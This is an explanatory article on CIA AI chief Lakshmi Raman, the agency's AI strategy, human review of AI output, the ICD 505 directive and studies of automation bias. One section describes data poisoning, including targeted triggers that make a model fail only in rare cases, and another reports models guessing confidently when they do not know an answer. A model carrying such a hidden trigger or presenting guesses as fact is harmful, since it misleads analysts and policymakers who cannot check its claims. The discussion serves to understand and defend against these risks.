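# Lakshmi Raman on responsible AI and human judgment at the CIA

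## Who is Lakshmi Raman, and what does the CIA's head of AI do?

Lakshmi Raman is a US intelligence officer who took charge of artificial intelligence at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the early 2020s. The CIA collects and analyses foreign intelligence for the US government and is one of the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community. Between 2023 and 2025, Raman spoke at public events, mostly industry conferences, about how the agency was using AI and which decisions it wanted people to make. Much of the public record of those talks consists of short trade press reports that mix her quoted words with the reporter's paraphrase, which is not always as reliable a guide to her views.

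### Career and post

Raman joined the CIA in 2002 as a software developer. The fullest list of her later jobs is in GovConExec's *Lakshmi Raman Delivers Keynote for the POC's 5th Annual Artificial Intelligence Summit*, a profile published around the time of a March 2024 conference. According to the profile, she led a team of application developers until the end of 2007, then worked as a manager for more than a decade. She became deputy chief of data science in January 2019, chief of data science in April 2020 and director of AI in November 2021. Two of the listed jobs overlap by almost a year, so the months are best taken as approximate. A speaker biography in Vanderbilt University's *Summit Speakers* also lists work on business analytics and on sharing information between the CIA and its partner agencies. Neither account mentions work as an intelligence analyst.

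Raman's title has varied. Potomac Officers Club's undated biography, *Lakshmi Raman*, gives it as "Director of Artificial Intelligence Innovation". In March 2024, the CIA used "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer" on the page for *Spies Supercharged* (2024), an episode of its podcast The Langley File. Vanderbilt's 2025 biography uses "Director, Office of Artificial Intelligence". These look like successive or parallel names for much the same job.

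It is unclear when the job began. The podcast's transcript dates the AI office to January 2021. GovConExec's list dates Raman's directorship from November 2021, while GovConWire's *CIA's Lakshmi Raman*, a report of a speech in February 2023, says the CIA created the director's post in January 2022. The dates could all be right if Raman took over an existing office and the agency made her post formal soon afterwards. None of the three accounts confirms this, and an error in any of them would explain the mismatch just as well.

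A chief AI officer is responsible for an agency's use and oversight of AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 generally required federal agencies to have one. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* quotes the White House budget office, which describes the duties as coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks. Raman's own account of the role emphasises coordination. The same outlet's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* paraphrases her as saying that the role is as strategic and collaborative as it is technical, and that without such a leader an organisation's AI work could fragment, comply less well with the rules and duplicate effort.

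It is unclear whether Raman still holds the post in December 2026. Her latest dated public remarks are from September 2025, and neither a departure nor a successor appears to have been announced. GovCIO's list of agency AI chiefs, updated on 19 October 2026, has no entry for the CIA, but it also omits the other intelligence agencies, so Raman's absence is little evidence of whether she has left. In a long discussion of technology in June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, described a reorganisation of the agency's digital directorate and a widespread adoption of AI, but did not name anyone in charge of it (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). The post's title may also have changed, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and several departments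 now have a "chief SI officer".

### What analysts produce, and why the agency wanted AI

*AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's own journal, describes the work that AI is supposed to help with. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, treats intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers, military planners and other officials cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they hand that work to an intelligence service. Its officers collect information, for example by recruiting sources, taking satellite photographs and intercepting communications, and its analysts make sense of it. The officials then receive a judgement that they usually cannot check for themselves.

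CIA analysts have more material than they can read. At a Vanderbilt University summit in April 2025, Raman imagined AI assistants that would help analysts get through "massive amounts of reporting from thousands of sources with all modalities", The Washington Times (2025) reported. "Modalities" here means kinds of material, such as text, images and sound. A system that sorts, translates or summarises reports changes how much of the material anyone looks at. It also changes who, or what, decides which reports get looked at, which is one reason the use of AI in this work raises questions of responsibility.

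Raman says the CIA's work with AI and data science dates to the 2010s, when its first data scientist began working with the technology. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request, "caught the intelligence community by storm" in late 2022, she says in Federal News Network's *Lakshmi Raman*. According to The Washington Times, the CIA had generative tools running on its top secret systems by April 2025.

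Generative AI systems sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact, often in the same fluent and confident prose as their true ones. This is a bigger problem in intelligence than in most office work, where somebody can check a claim. The final reader of intelligence often cannot, so an error the agency misses may never be caught.

An AI agent uses other software to carry out a task of several steps. It might search a database, open the files it finds, draft a summary and send the draft on. Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake can carry through later steps before a person sees it. In June 2025, Raman was enthusiastic about agents but cautious about where to use them. FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025) reported that she saw potential for them in some of the agency's enterprise operations, meaning the running of the organisation,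 but stopped short of connecting them to the intelligence mission.

The usual safeguard against both problems is a human in the loop, meaning a person reviews or decides before an AI system's output takes effect. The term applies both to an analyst who reads every source behind a summary and to one who approves dozens of summaries in an afternoon, barely checking them.

### The AI strategy

The director's first assignment was to write an AI strategy for the whole agency. The head of the CIA co-signed it in July 2022, GovConWire reported, and Raman said that it addressed targeting, collection, analysis, operations, digital innovation, science and technology, and internal business processes. The strategy came some months before generative AI surprised the intelligence community, so the agency was planning mainly for earlier machine learning systems, which sort, label and predict.

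The strategy had three parts. The first treats AI as a subject of intelligence, with the CIA monitoring its development in other countries. In the February 2023 speech, Raman named China, Iran and Russia as the main competitors and added that cheaper technology was putting AI within reach of "smaller foreign governments and non-governmental actors". Two years later, the emphasis had moved further towards China. Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security*, an account of the April 2025 summit, reports that Raman cited Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, and said that "Chinese models have closed the quality gap". The threats she listed included cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and AI-assisted drug production. This part of the strategy supplies the argument for the CIA to use AI quickly, though it does not cover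 how officers use it themselves.

The second part, AI as a "mission enabler", is the agency's own use of the technology. Descriptions of its scope vary slightly. "Mission" suggests spying and analysis, but GovCIO later summarized this part only as improving internal operations.

Most of Raman's statements on responsible use belong under the third part, governance and evaluation. She told the 2023 audience that AI should respect individual rights and liberties and use lawfully obtained data. She wanted systems to "incorporate human judgment and accountability at appropriate stages". GovConWire's summary adds the prevention of undesired bias, accountability for changes to a model, and documentation of each model's purpose, limitations and design outcomes. The list doesn't include hallucination, which fits the strategy's date. In April 2025 Raman spoke of human involvement in similar terms,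 saying, "We understand when it's important to have a human in the loop". Both statements commit the CIA to human review at some points but let the agency decide which, and neither report of the speeches lists them.

Raman later announced a fourth part at a GovCIO workshop in Washington. It is meant to directly support the CIA's core missions of objective analysis, intelligence collection, counterintelligence, and covert action when the president orders it. GovCIO's report gives the workshop's date only as "Tuesday". Raman was still describing three parts at Vanderbilt on 11 April 2025, so she probably announced the fourth after that, and the best guess is mid-2025.

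GovCIO describes the fourth part of the strategy as a shift towards embedding AI more deeply in daily work, and Raman's quoted remarks support that reading. She said the office was moving past "democratization", which meant giving data scientists and developers easy access to AI, to what she called commoditization: "How are we commoditizing AI, so it's available all the time". An ordinary officer using AI in daily work may not know how a model fails, as the data scientist who built it would to some extent. This change in intended user makes the governance and training that came before the fourth part more important.

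### What the office built

Much of the office's reported work is infrastructure, which Raman described in most detail at a March 2024 conference covered in GovConWire's *How the CIA Is Democratizing AI Access & Putting Data Governance in Place*.

One piece is a shared catalogue of models and data, part of a common platform that the CIA started in 2023. A team that needs, say, a model for translating a particular language can search the catalogue before building or buying its own. Raman said it was already running in production and served the whole intelligence community, and called it "a first effort of its kind specifically for the IC". The catalogue would be a good place for the documentation the strategy asks for, because an analyst could then see a model's known limits before relying on it. In her reported remarks, Raman does not say whether it holds such records.

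The second piece is a central service for running models, which Raman called "models-as-a-service". Data scientists put a model on the central platform once, and developers of other applications connect to it there, so teams don't each have to install the model, find computing power for it and keep it up to date. The service was still in development in March 2024. By April 2025, Vanderbilt's account listed a centralised platform for deploying models among the things Raman's office had created.

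Raman's reasons for this design were practical: easier access, a common method and better use of scarce computing power. But the design also affects responsibility. If a model proves unreliable, an agency with one shared copy can correct or withdraw it in one place, without first having to find dozens of private copies. However, sharing also spreads a fault further before anyone notices it. The stakes have since grown. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account of a 2026 conference by the think tank SCSP, says the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, revealed that the agency was managing more than 300 AI projects.

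Raman's office also helped set up the AI Learning Center, the agency's internal school for AI, which was running by February 2023. Training matters to the rest of the plan because human review is worth little if the reviewer does not know how the system goes wrong. Bennet (2024), in *CIA Artificial Intelligence Chief Lakshmi Raman Talks Leveraging Tech to Develop Human Analysts' Skills*, reported that the CIA was expanding AI training across all ranks to improve its analysts' skills rather than replace them. Raman told the GovCIO workshop that the training had to reach senior leaders and teach people "how to partner and do human-machine teaming". The office has also added partnerships with universities. None of these accounts gives the number of officers trained or any measure of what they learned.

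The CIA also established an AI governance council in 2023. It sounds like the closest thing to a check on the rest of the agency's AI work, but less is public about it than about the other parts. GovConWire's report of the March 2024 speech gives the council's name and the year it was established, but not who sits on it, how often it meets, or whether it can stop a project.

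## Who answers for intelligence that AI helped to produce?

Little is public about the governance council, so Raman's remarks are the best guide to how the CIA divides responsibility between its officers and its machines. She said much the same thing at three events in 2025: people decide what the AI is for, accept the risk of using it and make the decisions. She was less definite about how closely anyone has to check its output.

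### Raman's position

Raman gave her fullest answer on 10 June 2025 at the AWS Summit in Washington, a conference run by Amazon's cloud computing business. "It's really the humans who are taking on the risk", FedScoop quoted her as saying, and she added that humans also decide the intent and make the decisions. She then listed what a person decides about a machine's output, beginning with the level of oversight and the risk to take. FedScoop transcribed the last item as "whether to intervene, if possible", but GovCIO's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* transcribed it as "whether to continue". GovCIO's wording suggests that the system waits for a person's permission, while FedScoop's allows for a system that is already acting and that a person can't always stop.

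In both versions, a person chooses the level of oversight. A manager could decide that a low-risk tool needs only a monthly spot check, which would be consistent with Raman's position even though nobody would look at most of the output. Her position requires people to be in charge of the system, which is a weaker requirement than having a person review every result.

Her April remark at Vanderbilt about knowing "when it's important" to have a human in the loop also leaves room for some uses of AI without human review. That is sensible enough, since nobody needs to approve each result of a keyword search.

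Two of her other phrases sound stricter. In June she said the CIA should use AI agents "always with a human at the crucial step". Combs's *Will AI replace human workers?* quotes her on a September panel with staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, at a cybersecurity conference in Washington, describing "the human keeping an eye on everything that's happening". Taken literally, the second phrase requires much more work, because a person must watch every step rather than review one. The panel was partly about whether AI would take people's jobs, so she probably meant the remark more as reassurance than as a rule about review.

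She was most concrete about agents in office work, saying that an agent could help run the IT help desk or fill in a form for an employee to review and submit. Even these uses worried her, FedScoop reported. Models can drift, getting worse over time because the world no longer matches their data. Agents may also be harder to explain than simpler systems, and an agent drawing on several databases needs legal permission to use them. Unlike most intelligence analysis, the form is close to an ideal case for human review, because it is short, the employee probably knows the right answers, and nothing happens until the employee submits it.

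### The network example

Raman's main example of a person overruling or confirming AI comes from cybersecurity. Analysts have traditionally gone through network data by hand to find and block suspicious IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network. She said AI could do the sifting and leave the higher-level decisions to the analysts. Before the system takes an action such as blocking a connection, she wanted "a human who can make a judgment at the end".

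Her reason, in GovCIO's paraphrase, was that asking the same question several times can produce different answers. Generative AI usually works this way by design. It builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random from the likely candidates, so two runs can diverge early and reach different conclusions. If an address is classified as hostile in one run and harmless in the next, someone has to decide which result to act on.

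Inconsistency is a good reason for human review, but it is also the easiest kind of error to notice, because anyone can run the question twice and compare the answers. A mistake that the model makes every time would go unnoticed this way. The reviewer also sees only what the AI flags, so if it misses a hostile address, the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject. An analyst reading the data by hand might have caught the address, though with enough data they might well have missed it too.

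Blocking an address also has a natural pause before it, and people tend to discover a wrong block when a legitimate user complains. Most of the generative AI uses that Raman described at Vanderbilt have no such pause. The Washington Times reported that they included summarising, searching, suggesting ideas and helping analysts find counter-assumptions to their own arguments. Suggesting counter-assumptions is fairly safe, since an analyst can ignore a poor one. Summaries and searches are harder to supervise, because a summary affects what the analyst thinks before there is any decision to make, and nobody can reject a report that the search never returned.

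### What the directive adds

In her reported remarks from 2025, Raman does not directly say that an intelligence analyst answers for a mistaken assessment that AI helped to write, or that the analyst may overrule the AI. Both points come from *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common rules for the intelligence community. The directive was signed in January 2025, but its standing has been less certain since June 2026, when President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum it was written to advance.

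Under section D.6.a, intelligence personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. Section D.6.b(1) requires them to understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with and makes them accountable for following it. Under D.6.b(2), they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" a system's findings when appropriate.

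The directive is firmer on accountability than anything Raman said. She described who takes the risk, and the directive makes those people answerable for the result, even when nobody looked at the output. Its wording on review is about as open as hers. "Able to" lets officers review output but doesn't require them to, and "when appropriate" leaves the timing to someone's discretion. An officer could therefore follow the directive, never examine a particular piece of AI output, and still be accountable when it turned out to be wrong.

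The officials who oversee AI systems have duties too, not just the analysts who use them. Section D.4 gives each agency's chief AI officer oversight of its AI systems until they leave service. The agency must also work through that officer to set up a process for identifying who is accountable when a system's output is unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased. Raman held that post at the CIA. If an assessment goes wrong because a model has drifted and nobody withdrew it, both the analyst who relied on the model and the people who kept it running contributed to the mistake. The CIA does not appear to have published its process for deciding who is accountable in such a case.

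### Can the responsible person check the work?

Making someone responsible is a safeguard only if that person can tell when the AI is wrong. If an officer had to approve 200 AI summaries in an eight-hour day, they would have less than two and a half minutes for each. They could read each summary but not the reports behind it, so their approval would not show that the summary was accurate.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The participants weren't intelligence officers, but the result bears directly on the problem of volume, because an officer can accept a summary in a moment but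 has to go back to the sources to reject it properly.

Doctors are a closer match for analysts because both have to make judgements from incomplete evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for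 the others.

These doctors had training and were free to ignore the AI, roughly what the directive promises intelligence personnel, but the planted errors still hurt their work. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. The trial was also small, with no real patients at stake.

A study of future army officers is more favorable to Raman's position. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was 25 or younger. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human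 analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8% and 18% for only the rounds in which it was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been through extensive testing as when told it was still being tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

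The study doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets differed from the public in other ways, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group. The cadets were also no better at accepting correct advice. By the researchers' measure, both groups turned it down in about 45% of trials, though some of those people may have been confident in their first answer. The experiment tested whether people accept a wrong suggestion, but it couldn't test whether they notice something the AI left out, which is the harder problem in Raman's network example.

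The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also suggests that people can look more careless in laboratory experiments than they are at work. It counts nine earlier studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the other studies with a similar set-up. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly.

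Training and a real stake in the answer probably do reduce over-reliance, but neither gives an officer more time to check. Raman's position seems sound where the person deciding has the time and sources to check, but weak where output grows faster than the number of people reading it. One option is to concentrate checking at the point where a product leaves the agency. According to SCSP, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, argued for something like this in April 2026, saying that analysts should be free to experiment with AI as long as unrefined output doesn't reach policymakers. His proposal is more specific than anything in Raman's reported remarks. How an officer would check the output for accuracy is a separate problem.

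### The first AI-generated report

McCool spoke at the same conference as the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis. On 9 April 2026, Ellis said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

Accounts of the speech differ on how much people were involved in the report. SCSP, which hosted the event, called it "AI-assisted". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written "without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". "Assisted" could describe an analyst who used AI for a first draft, which would be unremarkable by 2026. The stronger descriptions may still be compatible with human review, because an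 officer could read the report before it goes out even if an AI wrote it alone.

The report fits Raman's position if an officer set the question, read the result and approved its release, however little of the text a person wrote. If it went to readers unreviewed, it conflicts with her call for human judgement at the end of the process, although an official could still argue that a human in the loop wasn't important in this case. Neither Government Executive nor SCSP identifies the report's subject, its readers or anyone who approved it.

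Ellis's plan for AI "coworkers" is close to the assistants that Raman had imagined a year earlier. The CIA intends to build them into its analysis software, within two years according to Semafor. Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Government Executive, but it will help to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the working standards of intelligence officers. People would remain involved.

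Drafting key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, may be the exception, because it is hard to draft a conclusion without doing some of the thinking. An analyst who starts from the AI's draft still makes the decision, as Raman wants, but sees the AI's answer before forming their own.

Ellis also said that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", with officers managing teams of AI agents. That goes further than Raman's June 2025 recommendation to use agents for business functions, away from what FedScoop called the mission edge. It also makes the problem of volume worse. Managers already answer for work they haven't checked line by line, but the people on their teams answer for it too. AI agents can't share the blame, so under the directive the officers and the agency that employs them would bear all of it.

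### "Smart risks"

Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, addressed the subject on 30 June 2026, at the same Amazon conference where Raman had spoken a year before. According to the CIA's text of the speech, he said that "only people can decide which path to follow" and that good intelligence will always require good judgement. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes slightly different wording from the day itself, with the same meaning. Ratcliffe's statement agrees with Raman but is even more general, because it is about who chooses the agency's direction and doesn't commit anyone to reviewing a particular output.

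The new emphasis was on speed. Ratcliffe said the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", because no approach to new technology is free of risk. This is consistent with Raman's earlier statement that people decide how much risk to take. She had even wanted AI to speed up the agency's approval of its own computer systems, though she added that "we also still need to be safe". But correcting course depends on someone noticing the mistake. It is reasonable to expect someone to notice a faulty help desk agent, but much less reasonable to expect them to notice a false statement in an assessment, which the reader may have no way to check.

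Outside rules did not settle the matter either. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security did not directly address how much human involvement the use of AI tools requires, Insurance Journal reported. The same month, the Defense Department revised its principles for choosing battle targets so that AI could take the first step while people monitor it. Those principles don't govern the CIA, but they show how broadly human involvement can be interpreted. A person monitoring a running system is "keeping an eye on everything", in Raman's phrase, without having approved anything in advance.

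Ratcliffe also described a reorganisation that will give more officers access to AI. The Directorate of Digital Innovation has become the Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that the directorate has lost its open-source intelligence work and that its offensive cyber work has moved to the Center for Cyber Intelligence. The agency is standardising its data and promises to train officers on the new tools, which Ratcliffe wants to reach "every officer in every position".

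The CIA is also buying technology faster. Ratcliffe said it made nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months, whereas a single large purchase could once take two years, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. Not all of these acquisitions will have been AI. But the directive requires officers to understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with, so the faster new systems arrive, the more the CIA depends on its training keeping up. Ratcliffe did not say where the AI office or its governance council now sits, or whether either has a say in which tools the agency buys.

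## How does Raman propose to catch false or biased output and show its sources?

In public, Raman has mostly said that the person using an AI system should check its output. At the AWS Summit in Washington on 26 June 2024, she said that using AI safely meant officers were "able to look at the output and validate it for accuracy", MeriTalk reported. She also wanted them to understand "that what they're seeing is AI-generated output".

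On bias, MeriTalk paraphrases Raman as saying she works closely with the CIA's Office of General Counsel and its Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties. The article doesn't explain what either office does about bias. GovCIO Media's account of the same session, *CIA, Army Tech Leaders Cite Speed, Safety in AI Priorities*, doesn't mention bias.

Some of the tasks she described that day are hard to check, such as translating and transcribing foreign material so that analysts can filter it. An analyst who needs a machine translation may not be able to read the original, and so may not be able to tell whether a translation that makes sense is accurate.

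Raman linked labelling to making users feel "very comfortable with" the technology. That comfort could make them check its output less carefully if, as in the annotation experiment, people who favour AI correct it less. Labels alone don't solve this, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial knew they were reading ChatGPT's suggestions and still seem to have trusted the planted errors.

### Poisoned data and drifting models

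Raman discussed the technical risks in an earlier interview with Federal News Network, probably in late 2023. The page is undated, but Bennet's summary of the interview advertises a March 2024 conference as upcoming, and the summary's web address suggests December 2023.

One of the biggest risks Raman named was data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or skewed material in the data used to train a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of official US guidance, says this material can be disinformation or something subtler, such as a statistical bias. When AI is used to detect cyberattacks, as in the network example Raman gave later, poisoning can make the attacks harder to spot.

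Poisoning changes the model itself, so it can produce errors even from honest sources. With ordinary deception, an AI system can work properly and still mislead the analyst, for example by accurately summarising a false story that a foreign government placed in a newspaper.

In Federal News Network's paraphrase, the CIA responded by monitoring the models' outputs as well as the usual interfaces that connect them to other software. Bennet adds that human specialists evaluate what goes into the models and what comes out. This should catch poisoning that affects a lot of the output. But a careful attacker would make the model go wrong only in rare cases, such as when a particular company comes up, and a sample of ordinary output would probably look fine.

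Knowing where the training data came from would help with that. ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505, calls for minimum standards for documenting training data, including for models that agencies buy. This documentation gives investigators a starting point, though it can't prove that a dataset is clean.

The other technical risk Raman raised in the interview is drift, which can make a model less accurate even without an attacker. For example, a model that learned to spot weapons shipments from certain shipping terms will miss more shipments once smugglers change the terms they use. It will keep producing results, with no error message.

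Raman proposed to catch drift by evaluating tools continually and training officers to notice when output quality changes. Evaluation is the more convincing method. If a tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, its error rate doubles, but an officer who reads 20 results a day will see about two mistakes instead of one and could easily attribute that to chance. A regular test against known answers would show the decline much more clearly. Section D.5.e of ICD 505 requires agencies to test for "unexpected performance shifts", though each agency can decide how often. Section D.4 also requires periodic audits and a way for users to give feedback on a system's performance.

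A model with clean, current data can still hallucinate, or produce false output. In their joint March 2024 strategy for open-source intelligence (intelligence from public and commercial information), the CIA and ODNI called for new tradecraft and training to deal with false output from generative AI, according to The Washington Times (2024). The main safeguard against hallucination in Raman's remarks is the officer who checks the output.

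### Two meanings of bias

Raman's choice of two offices makes most sense for the "unlawful discriminatory bias" that ICD 505 prohibits. That would include a system unlawfully singling people out for scrutiny because of their ethnicity, a problem that lawyers and civil liberties officials are well placed to deal with.

The directive leaves analytic bias, meaning bias in how analysts reach conclusions, to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203. Examples include giving too much weight to English-language newspapers or to what the agency already believes. ICD 203 requires analysts to use methods that "reveal and mitigate bias" and to consider contrary information. Spotting a skewed summary of another country's politics requires knowledge of that country, which lawyers usually lack.

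AI could make this kind of bias harder to see. A system that draws on an agency's past reports may repeat the agency's existing view in new words, and an analyst could mistake that for independent support. Raman suggested at the 2024 summit that AI could help analysts generate counterarguments, GovCIO Media reported. That is worth doing, but if a model has little information about a country, its counterarguments will have the same gap.

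In a March 2024 episode of the CIA's podcast *The Langley Files*, Raman spoke of "training models without bias". Taken literally, that probably can't be done, since any choice of training data favours some sources over others. The directive's goal of mitigating unintended bias is more realistic.

### Labels, documentation and sources

People use "transparency" to mean at least three things: labelling AI output, documenting a model's purpose and limits, and tracing a claim to its source. Readers can learn from a label to be careful and from documentation what kinds of mistake to expect, but they need the source to find out whether a particular claim is true.

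Raman's 2024 remark on labelling was about the officers who use the tools. Section D.6.b of ICD 505 goes further and requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. An agency can leave out the notice if operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. The rule also doesn't cover free public AI tools that officers use lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced", so it is unclear whether an analyst who completely rewrites an AI draft still has to label it.

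Raman has also addressed documentation, since the CIA's AI strategy called for records of each model's purpose and limitations. Section D.4.d of the directive requires agencies to document their models in a shared registry once the intelligence community's chief AI officer designates one. That officer also decides what the entries contain, so the directive doesn't guarantee that an analyst will find a model's known weaknesses in the registry.

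In the same podcast episode, Juliane Gallina, then Raman's boss, gave the clearest CIA statement on tracing claims to their sources. She said that CIA analysts always provide source material to explain their conclusions, and that generative AI must also let them "trace back to source material". Raman spoke shortly afterwards and said output should be "sound", but didn't mention sources.

Section D.7.b of ICD 505 requires agencies to keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Under Section D.7.c, AI must, when relevant, allow officers to follow the existing standards for analysis and sourcing, so those standards still apply to assessments made with AI.

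ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, sets the sourcing standard. Whenever a judgement depends on a source, the report needs an endnote that would let a reader find it. The note should point to the most original usable source, and the report should describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age or a possible motive to deceive. If the source is a web page that may change, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year.

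ICD 206 applies only to designated types of finished report that an agency sends to outside readers, so it doesn't cover an AI summary that an analyst reads and closes. Its definition of a finished report also assumes the agency has "reviewed or validated" it. The CIA's first AI-generated report would be hard to reconcile with that definition if nobody read it before its release.

Since December 2024, a companion standard for open sources, ICS 206-01, has also included rules for how officers cite generative AI, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, the citation must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. A different model version or prompt (the user's instruction) can produce a different summary of the same documents.

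### An invented example

Suppose a foreign newspaper reports that a port authority has closed a pier for ten days of repairs. An AI system summarises the article for a CIA analyst and gets one detail wrong, saying the navy closed the pier. The mistake is plausible, and it makes routine maintenance look like possible military activity.

The analyst opens the article, sees the error and corrects it. The newspaper was repeating a notice on the port authority's website, so the analyst reads the notice and cites it as the more original source. The analyst describes the authority in the endnote as a government body that might have reasons to hide naval activity, and saves a copy of the page.

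The analyst thinks the closure is probably routine. ICD 203 requires them to keep that judgement separate from the reported fact, and it defines "probably" as a likelihood of 55 to 80%. If "probably" came from the AI's draft, the analyst has to decide whether they mean it. The finished report discloses that AI helped produce it and names the tool.

This works because the analyst can read the newspaper's language. If they had relied on a machine translation, it could have contained the same error, and the summary would have appeared to match its source.

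### What checking costs

Checking everything AI produces can take more time than the AI saves. Suppose an article takes ten minutes to read and its AI summary takes one. An analyst would need 500 minutes to read 50 articles, but 550 minutes to read the 50 summaries and check each against the full article.

If the analyst checks only the five articles used in the report, the total falls to 100 minutes. This is probably the sensible way to work, but it leaves 45 summaries unchecked. If one of them omitted an important detail, the analyst will have put that article aside. The sourcing rules won't reveal the omission, because the analyst has no reason to cite an article they rejected.

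A citation can also be genuine without supporting the claim attached to it. An AI system might cite the pier article for the unsupported statement that the navy closed the pier. The link would work, and a record that the article went into the system wouldn't expose the error. ICD 206 says a source's relevance should be "clearly apparent" to a reader who consults it, which is a good test, but someone has to open the source to apply it. Checking would be much faster if the software showed the relevant passage beside each claim.

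### How often current models are wrong

How much checking is worth the time depends partly on how often the AI makes things up. One measure, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, is how often a model guesses on the AA-Omniscience questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

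The 59% figure is the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the other 30, it would give about 18 wrong answers.

The test result also isn't an error rate for the CIA, because the test measures what a model does when it doesn't know a fact, whereas an analyst who asks for a summary supplies the text. A model that guesses when it doesn't know an answer may or may not summarise a document accurately. It is also unclear which models the CIA uses for which tasks. At the 2024 summit, Amazon announced that it would offer two of Anthropic's models to the intelligence community, GovCIO Media reported, but the announcement doesn't show which models CIA analysts use in 2026.

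The range from 4% to 59% suggests that the choice of model can greatly affect how much an officer has to catch. The CIA could measure this for its own work by having each model summarize documents that its analysts have already read closely, then counting the false statements and important omissions.

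## Which rules did Raman say the CIA follows, and do they still apply?

In 2023, Raman listed principles for the CIA's use of AI that closely match the intelligence community's ethics guidance, and in 2024 she pledged that the agency would follow President Biden's executive order on AI. The ethics guidance probably still applies, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and in June 2026 replaced the national security memorandum that resulted from it. The detailed policy due by September 2026 does not appear to be public.

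### The guidance behind the 2023 speech

ODNI issued its Principles of AI Ethics for the Intelligence Community in 2020, along with a longer AI Ethics Framework. The principles are broad commitments, such as obeying the law and reducing bias. The framework is a practical guide for people who buy, build or use AI systems.

Raman's speech of 16 February 2023 follows the framework almost phrase by phrase on lawful data, individual rights, human judgement "at appropriate stages", bias, documentation and changes to models. The framework also calls for testing in proportion to the risks, understandable methods where practicable, and periodic reviews, none of which appear in GovConWire's account of the speech.

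This helps explain why Raman was vague about human review. She was describing a standard for the whole intelligence community, whose agencies use AI for very different jobs. Under the framework, each agency decides at which stages human review is appropriate.

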